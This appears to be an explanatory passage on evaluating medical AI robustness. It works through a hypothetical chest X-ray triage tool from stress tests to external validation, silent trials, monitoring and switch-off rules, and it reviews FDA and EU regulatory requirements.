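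A patient's location matters partly because diseases are more common in some places than others. Suppose a patient's symptoms are five times as likely with malaria as with other causes of fever. Where malaria causes 20% of fevers, these symptoms raise the odds of malaria from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of 56%. Where it causes one fever in 1,000, the probability is about 0.5% even with these symptoms. The same message should therefore lead to an urgent blood test in the first country but usually not in the second. Available drugs and local resistance to antibiotics can also change the right answer.

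A rewording test might score a model as consistent for giving identical advice in both countries if the researchers changed the name of the city and wrongly assumed that the answer should stay the same. A better test would include some cases where the place should affect the advice and others where it shouldn't, and would count both missed and unnecessary changes as errors.

Severity matters most when a patient asks whether to go to hospital. The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, appeared the following month, also in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and such models are least safe at the clinical extremes. An average over mostly moderate cases would hide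 these failures, much as an average over mostly ordinary scans hides errors on rare anatomy.

### Would a clinician ever write this?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, two doctors rated how realistic the tests in 33 studies were. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might give a model that question or task in routine work. Tests with mistakes in their text could still count, since real notes contain mistakes. Eleven studies (33%) used only plausible tests, three used both plausible and implausible ones, and 19 used only implausible ones.

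In 15 of those 19, the problem was deception that would not arise in real clinical work, such as hidden instructions designed to make the model misbehave. Three did not match any real clinical process. The reviewers marked down the last, MedPerturb, another study by Gourabathina and colleagues, for changing the patient's basic attributes. Plausible tests were somewhat more common when the team included an expert in the relevant field (8 of 19 studies, against 3 of 14), but the numbers are small.

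Some of the ratings are debatable. The reviewers rated one study that added small talk to questions from the American medical licensing exam as deceptive, yet a doctor who dictates notes in front of a patient could easily produce such text. They also rejected the 2025 study of invented diseases and laboratory values, but false details get into real records, for example when someone copies a paragraph from the wrong patient's notes. The discharge-note study in *The Lancet Digital Health* came too late for the review but might have received the same rating for the same reason.

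An implausible change to an input can be the best way to find out what a model relies on. Swapping the side markers on X-rays, which nobody does in practice, showed that a COVID-19 classifier responded to them. Changing only a patient's sex is just as artificial, but it isolates the effect of sex better than comparing two real patients could. Plausibility matters much more to a hospital that wants to know how often a model will go wrong. Even then, plausibility is not enough, because a change may satisfy the validity rules for coded records and still alter the correct answer.

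Researchers could estimate the effect of wording in practice by using real patient messages instead of inventing changes. Doctors would list the medical facts in each message, and the model would answer the original message and the list several times each. If the advice differed more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, either the patient's wording had affected it or the doctors had left out something that mattered. A second doctor could check which.

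## Testing a model before it is used on patients

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to install a chest X-ray tool in ten hospitals. The tool checks for a collapsed lung, which can kill a patient within hours. When it detects signs of one, it moves the X-ray to the front of the queue for a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis. Doctors call this kind of sorting triage. The company trained the tool on X-rays from three other hospitals, and it detected 93% of the collapsed lungs in held-out X-rays from those three.

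The 93% figure is weak evidence of how the tool will perform at the ten new hospitals. A careful company would test it in stages, starting with altered films on a computer and ending with patients, because faults do the least harm if they are found before anyone's care depends on the tool.

### A written list of changes

Before testing, the company should write down which changes the tool has to withstand and how well it must perform under each. Otherwise, staff will probably test the tool on whatever data they have and call it robust without specifying which changes it can withstand.

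In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model against a robustness specification, a list derived from the model's intended task. Each entry should pair something that degrades the data with the performance measure to be protected. Their example for a program that drafts MRI reports has ten entries, including scanners from the four largest vendors, common imaging faults, typing errors in the request and images that are not MRI scans.

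Part of the list for the triage tool might look like this:

| Change | Why it might matter | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Portable X-ray machine | Patients are sicker and often lying down | Finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs |
| Machine from a manufacturer not in the training data | Sharpness and contrast differ | Finds at least 85% |
| No chest drain in the film | The tool may have learned to recognise the drain | Finds at least 85% |
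| Black and white inverted | Some archives store films this way | Same result, or a refusal |
| Slight blur | The patient moved | Result changes for at most 2% of films |
| Collapsed lung in 1% of films instead of 2% | More of the alarms are false | At least one alarm in six is correct |

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A tool that identified collapsed lungs by recognising drains could score well on past X-rays and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones it is meant to find.

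Xian and colleagues prefer to test models with errors that occur in practice, such as misspelled drug names or swapped medical terms, rather than with adversarial attacks that limit only the size of a change, such as the number of altered characters in a health record. They consider it sufficient to cover the problems that people commonly expect. That is reasonable for accidental changes, but a list of expected problems will miss any that its writers did not think of. The researchers at Mount Sinai, for example, found their inverted films only by looking through the images by hand.

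Most of their example entries also lack a pass mark. "Common imaging artifacts" does not specify how strong the artefacts are or how much accuracy the program may lose, so two companies could satisfy the entry with very different models. The example allows the program to refuse poor images but sets no limit on how many, and the retinal screening programmes showed how badly a high refusal rate can affect patients.

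Still, most developers would have to do more than they do now to meet even a loose list of robustness tests. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. (The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would make these 16, five, three and two models.) The most common evidence, found for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee robustness, because how the datasets are related is usually unknown. The survey covers only what developers reported, so some may have tested more.

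The company's engineers should not be the only people who write the list of changes to test. Balendran and colleagues note that people encounter different changes depending on their role. Developers see how results vary with the training settings, while clinicians and patients are more likely to experience the effects of using a model somewhere new. For example, a radiographer would probably think of a patient who cannot sit up before a programmer would.

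FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for medical AI published in the *BMJ* in 2025, makes three recommendations on robustness. Developers should identify the likely sources of variation in the data at the start, train on data that represent the real world, and then evaluate and improve the model under realistic variation. This is sound advice, but it leaves developers to decide how much variation is enough. The requirements in the table above are one way to decide that before anyone has an interest in lowering them.

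### Stress tests

The company can test some entries by altering films it already has. It can blur them, as in a corruption benchmark, invert them, or edit out the side markers.

The test should compare results film by film as well as in total. Suppose the tool finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in the original films and 176 after a slight blur. It may have missed 14 that it found before and found ten that it had missed, for a net loss of four. In that case the blur changed the result for 24 films, or 12%, far above the list's 2% limit.

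In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that, where the risk justifies it, companies test how well a model performs under foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use.

As with the simulated faults in retinal photographs, a tool that passes may still fail on real blur, or on a change that is not on the list. Some of the listed changes are also impossible to simulate. Editing a film cannot turn an outpatient into a patient in intensive care, and digitally erasing a chest drain may leave traces that the tool responds to. The company needs real films from other hospitals to test these changes.

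### External validation at ten hospitals

The company now collects past films from the ten hospitals. Several choices can make the result look better than it should. If the company leaves out blurred films, the test films will be easier to read than those in actual use. If the developers adjust the threshold after seeing the results, the films are no longer an independent test. If the radiologists who decide which patients had a collapsed lung can see the tool's output, they may become more likely to agree with it.

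In its draft, the FDA recommends precautions against all three. Companies should process test data only as the device would in real use, keep the data away from the developers, and hide the device's output from whoever sets the correct answer. Test data should generally come from sites that did not contribute to development. The FDA suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate and considers a single site generally inadequate.

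Even when a model is tested at ten hospitals, the number of patients with the condition at each one matters more than the number of hospitals. If 2% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a hospital needs 1,000 X-rays to supply 20 cases.

Sensitivity measured on 20 cases is only a rough estimate. One way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If the tool finds a share p of n cases, the 95% interval is:

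[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A tool that finds 90 of 100 cases and one that finds 18 of 20 both have a measured sensitivity of 0.90, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 0.83 to 0.94 for the first and 0.70 to 0.97 for the second. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit of 1.03 for 18 of 20, which is impossible because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. For 20 of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, although 20 patients are too few to show that the tool never misses a case.

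These are the results at the ten hospitals:

| Hospital | Cases | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.90–0.97 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 |
| D | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.80 |
| H | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.70–0.97 |
| J | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.89 |
| The other five together | 300 | 276 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.95 |
| All ten together | 730 | 651 | 0.89 | 0.87–0.91 |

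The tool misses more than a quarter of collapsed lungs at hospital D, but if the company reported only the combined sensitivity of 0.89, every hospital would expect it to find about nine in ten. Averaging the ten hospitals' sensitivities with equal weight gives 0.88, which also hides the low sensitivity at D.

Reporting the result from the worst hospital can mislead when that hospital is small. J has the lowest figure, but it is based on ten patients and its interval includes 0.89, so the tool may work as well there as anywhere. Small hospitals tend to end up at the bottom (and at the top) of such a ranking by luck. If ten hospitals had 20 cases each and the tool's true sensitivity were 0.90 at all of them, there would still be a 76% chance that at least one hospital measured 0.80 or less.

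The company should therefore publish every hospital's result with its interval, and compare the interval with the 85% requirement. Hospital A passes because its whole interval is above 85%, and D fails because its whole interval is below. The intervals for C, H and J include 85%, so the data don't show whether these hospitals meet the requirement. A hospital with only 20 cases cannot pass, because even if the tool finds all 20, the interval starts at 84%. A hospital where the tool finds 90% of cases needs about 200 cases to pass, which requires about 10,000 films.

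Statisticians often deal with small sites by fitting one model to all the hospitals, which pulls each small hospital's estimate towards the average. This usually gives better estimates, but it assumes that hospital J resembles the others. If J is small because it is a rural hospital with an old machine, the company needs to test that assumption.

The company also has to compare results within each hospital. Half of hospital D's cases came from a new machine whose manufacturer was not in the training data. The tool found 24 of those 50 cases, and 48 of the 50 from D's other machines. The problem is therefore the new machine, not the hospital, and it will appear at hospital A as soon as A buys the same machine.

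In the draft, the FDA recommends breaking down results by sex, age, race, disease, site and equipment, among other things. A company needs enough patients for a statistically firm result in a subgroup only if it makes a claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, a reasonable number is enough. This is realistic, since few studies could recruit 200 cases in every subgroup, but a company can follow the advice and still not know whether its device works for women over 80, for example.

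If the company retrains the tool on films from D's new machine, it needs fresh films to test the new version. Even with more films, external validation will not reveal a shortcut that works at all ten hospitals, or any difference between archived films and those the software receives in routine use.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on films from current patients, but nobody who treats patients sees its output. The company learns whether films reach the software complete and on time, how many the tool rejects, and how many alarms it would raise each day. The trial's results are also easier to interpret than those of a trial in which clinicians see the alerts, because the tool cannot influence anyone's care.

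In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicted from ultrasound scans whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when they ran it silently on new patients. If the hospital had skipped this stage, doctors would have received useless predictions. Kwong and colleagues traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

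A silent trial would reveal a large fault, such as an inverted image feed, within days. Smaller faults take longer to find because detecting them requires more cases. A hospital that takes 20 chest films a day, with a collapsed lung in 2% of them, needs 250 days to collect 100 such cases.

The trial also needs a rule for cases where the tool flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed. Ignoring the finding would be indefensible, but telling the treating doctor at once means the trial is no longer silent. A separate radiologist could review disagreements every day and call the ward when a patient is in danger.

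A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the tool. Radiologists may come to ignore its alarms, or trust it so much that they read films it has not flagged less carefully.

### A prospective study

In the next stage, radiologists see the reordered queue and the company measures whether patients benefit. The main results are now how long patients with a collapsed lung wait for treatment and what happens to everyone else, rather than sensitivity.

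The patients a triage tool does not flag also matter, because the tool does not make radiologists read faster. If each film takes five minutes and the tool moves eight films from the back of the queue to the front, every film they pass waits 40 minutes longer. One of those delayed films may belong to a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed, and who would have been safer without the tool. The more false alarms the tool raises, the longer this patient waits.

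For the same reason, the company should not randomise individual patients. Patients in the comparison group would be in the same queue and would wait longer because of the tool, which would make the tool look more beneficial than it is. It would be better to choose at random which weeks each hospital uses the tool.

In its draft, the FDA distinguishes tests of a model alone from tests of a person using the device. For software that helps doctors read images, it says the main evidence usually comes from studies comparing doctors' performance with and without the software. Such a study could show whether radiologists read more accurately with the software, but it would not reproduce the queue of cases they face at work if they read stored images in a quiet room. The nurses in the Thai eye clinics had problems with slow connections and distant referrals that no test of reading accuracy would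 have found.

A prospective study is too small to rule out rare harms. If the tool causes no serious harm to 1,000 patients in the study, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The results also reflect the hospitals as they were during the study.

### Monitoring and a rule for switching off

Once the tool is in use, the company and the hospitals have to notice when something changes. Balendran and colleagues compare this to drug monitoring, which governments set up after thalidomide harmed thousands of unborn children in ways trials had not revealed.

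The easiest signals to monitor do not require anyone to know the correct diagnosis. Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest films a day and the tool normally flags 5% of them, or 15. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the hospital investigates whenever the tool flags more than 26 films in a day or fewer than 4, it will have about one false alarm a year. An inverted feed or a faulty software update would probably trigger an investigation on the first day, but a slow loss of sensitivity would not.

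To detect that, the hospital needs patients' confirmed diagnoses. It might review the last 50 cases of collapsed lung and switch the tool off if the tool missed 11 or more.

| True sensitivity | Chance that one review switches the tool off |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 42% |
| 0.70 | 92% |

A stricter rule would catch a fall to 0.80 more often but would also switch off a tool that was working properly more often. The hospital with 20 films a day would need about four months to collect 50 cases, so small hospitals should pool their results with others that use the same machines.

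The count of missed cases can be wrong. If radiologists look harder at flagged films, they will overlook more collapsed lungs in the unflagged ones, and the tool's sensitivity will seem higher than it is. A hospital can check by having a second radiologist read a random sample of unflagged films, but this takes a lot of work because, with the figures above and a sensitivity of 0.90, only about one unflagged film in 475 contains a collapsed lung.

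The rule should also specify who may switch the tool off without asking the company, how radiologists will order their queue when it is off, and what evidence would justify switching it on again. Some events, such as the arrival of a machine from an untested manufacturer, should stop the tool immediately, without waiting for statistical analysis. Michigan's sepsis shutdown depended on nurses noticing too many alerts, but radiologists are less likely to notice that a triage tool has stopped flagging scans.

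Regulators have begun to treat planned withdrawal as a normal part of a device's life cycle. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate sections on monitoring, performance in real use and the planned withdrawal of a model, which it calls "sunsetting".

### What the FDA asks

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers most of the stages above, but it is not binding, and the final version would not be either. The agency put finishing the guidance on its second-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the following year.

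The draft is least demanding about monitoring. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these devices, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in the application unless the rules for that type of device call for one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for the riskiest devices. All manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But if a triage tool starts missing more cases, the problem may never be reported, because the radiologist eventually finds the collapsed lung and nobody connects the delay with the tool.

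If a company submits a plan, the FDA suggests that it cover changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device. The agency also mentions corrupted data, such as missing values or duplicate records.

Normally a company may need the FDA's permission to change a device significantly. The FDA's separate guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out how a company can use its original application to describe future changes, its methods for making and testing them, and their risks. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the company can then make each covered change without a new application. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 after public comment, according to the National Law Review.

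Such a plan would suit the problem at hospital D. The company could state in advance that it will retrain the tool when a machine from a new manufacturer comes into use, and release the new version only if it meets the 85% requirement. It should test that version on films from all the machines, old and new, because retraining can improve performance on one machine while reducing it on another. If the tests are too weak to detect such a fault, the plan would only let the company distribute it faster.

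The FDA has not decided how to regulate generative AI, such as language models that answer patients' questions. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which is not draft or final guidance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to examine these devices somewhat as medical schools examine doctors, because nobody can test every possible question. A device would first be tested on a benchmark of knowledge and safety, and the company would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial.

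Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This makes sense only if the monitoring would catch a fault soon enough. A hospital with 300 films a day would collect 50 confirmed cases for the triage tool in little more than a week, but collecting them could take months at a smaller hospital or for a rarer condition, and patients could be at risk during that time.

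### What European law asks

In the European Union, a device like the triage tool has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by people or other systems. They must also resist manipulation, for instance through poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

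Article 15 covers both accidental and deliberate changes but sets no numerical thresholds, so a company could not tell from it whether a sensitivity of 0.72 at one hospital in ten is acceptable. Xian and colleagues criticize the whole Act for the same reason, and offer their specifications as a way to turn its general duties into specific tests.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), AI devices that need an independent body's assessment under the device rules now have until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than before. The amendments also limit some of the Act's requirements where the device rules already protect patients at least as well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set the details. Until it does, manufacturers cannot know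 how much Article 15 will add to what they already do.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", which no longer includes AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient. This will probably affect software inside other products more than the triage tool, which is itself a medical device. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that medical devices did not get the full exemption that machinery did.

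Another part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to change the device rules too. The proposal would put some software in a lower risk class and let manufacturers rely more on published literature and computer-based tests. The Parliament and the Council were still considering it in July 2026. If it moved a product into a class that needs no independent assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties would presumably not apply to that product either.

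### The evidence published for cleared devices

A hospital may find very little public information about where a company tested its device. Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved. Of these summaries, 93 did not report a test at more than one site, and 126 contained only evidence from past data. The team also trained models to detect collapsed lungs using chest X-rays from one hospital, then tested them on X-rays from others. The models performed worse on the X-rays from other hospitals, which a test at a single site could have missed.

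The number of AI medical devices has grown much faster than the evidence for them. Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Only about 56% had a clinical performance study in their public summaries. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter considered age groups.

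These audits cover only the evidence that companies published. The FDA may have seen more, but hospitals cannot use evidence they have not seen. If the FDA finalises its draft as written, it will recommend that the labelling describe the study sites, the sample size and the performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals. With such labelling, the ten hospitals could have seen D's result before they bought the tool.

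### Broad validation or local testing

Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Good results at ten hospitals do not guarantee good results at an eleventh, and they become outdated even at the original ten. Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, ranked patients well at four health systems but needed a different threshold at each, which could not have been found using data from other hospitals.

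One argument for broad validation is that a single hospital may have too few patients to test a tool reliably. With ten cases of collapsed lung, hospital J cannot tell whether the tool finds 50% of them or 85%. Many small hospitals also have nobody who could run a local test. And a tool can score well on a local test by using a shortcut, such as recognising the portable X-ray machine that takes most of the hospital's films of collapsed lungs. Testing the tool at other hospitals may expose the shortcut.

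FUTURE-AI sensibly recommends both external evaluation and a check of local validity, but does not settle which should count for more. The limits of small samples suggest using the local check to detect severe failures and external evaluation to measure smaller differences in performance. Twenty local cases of collapsed lung are enough to detect a severe failure. If a faulty connection has reduced the tool's sensitivity to 0.30, it will almost certainly find 12 or fewer of the 20, which would almost never happen at 0.90. But 20 cases cannot reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 0.80 from 0.90, even though the tool would miss twice as many collapsed lungs at 0.80.

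Broad validation should therefore be the main basis for deciding whether the tool is good enough to sell, because only the combined data can reveal moderate faults and show which machines or patients they affect. Each hospital should then run a short silent trial to check the connection, set its threshold and refuse the tool if the results are far from what the company promised. Hospital D, with 100 cases of its own, is large enough to do more, and could have rejected the tool even if the other nine hospitals had been satisfied.
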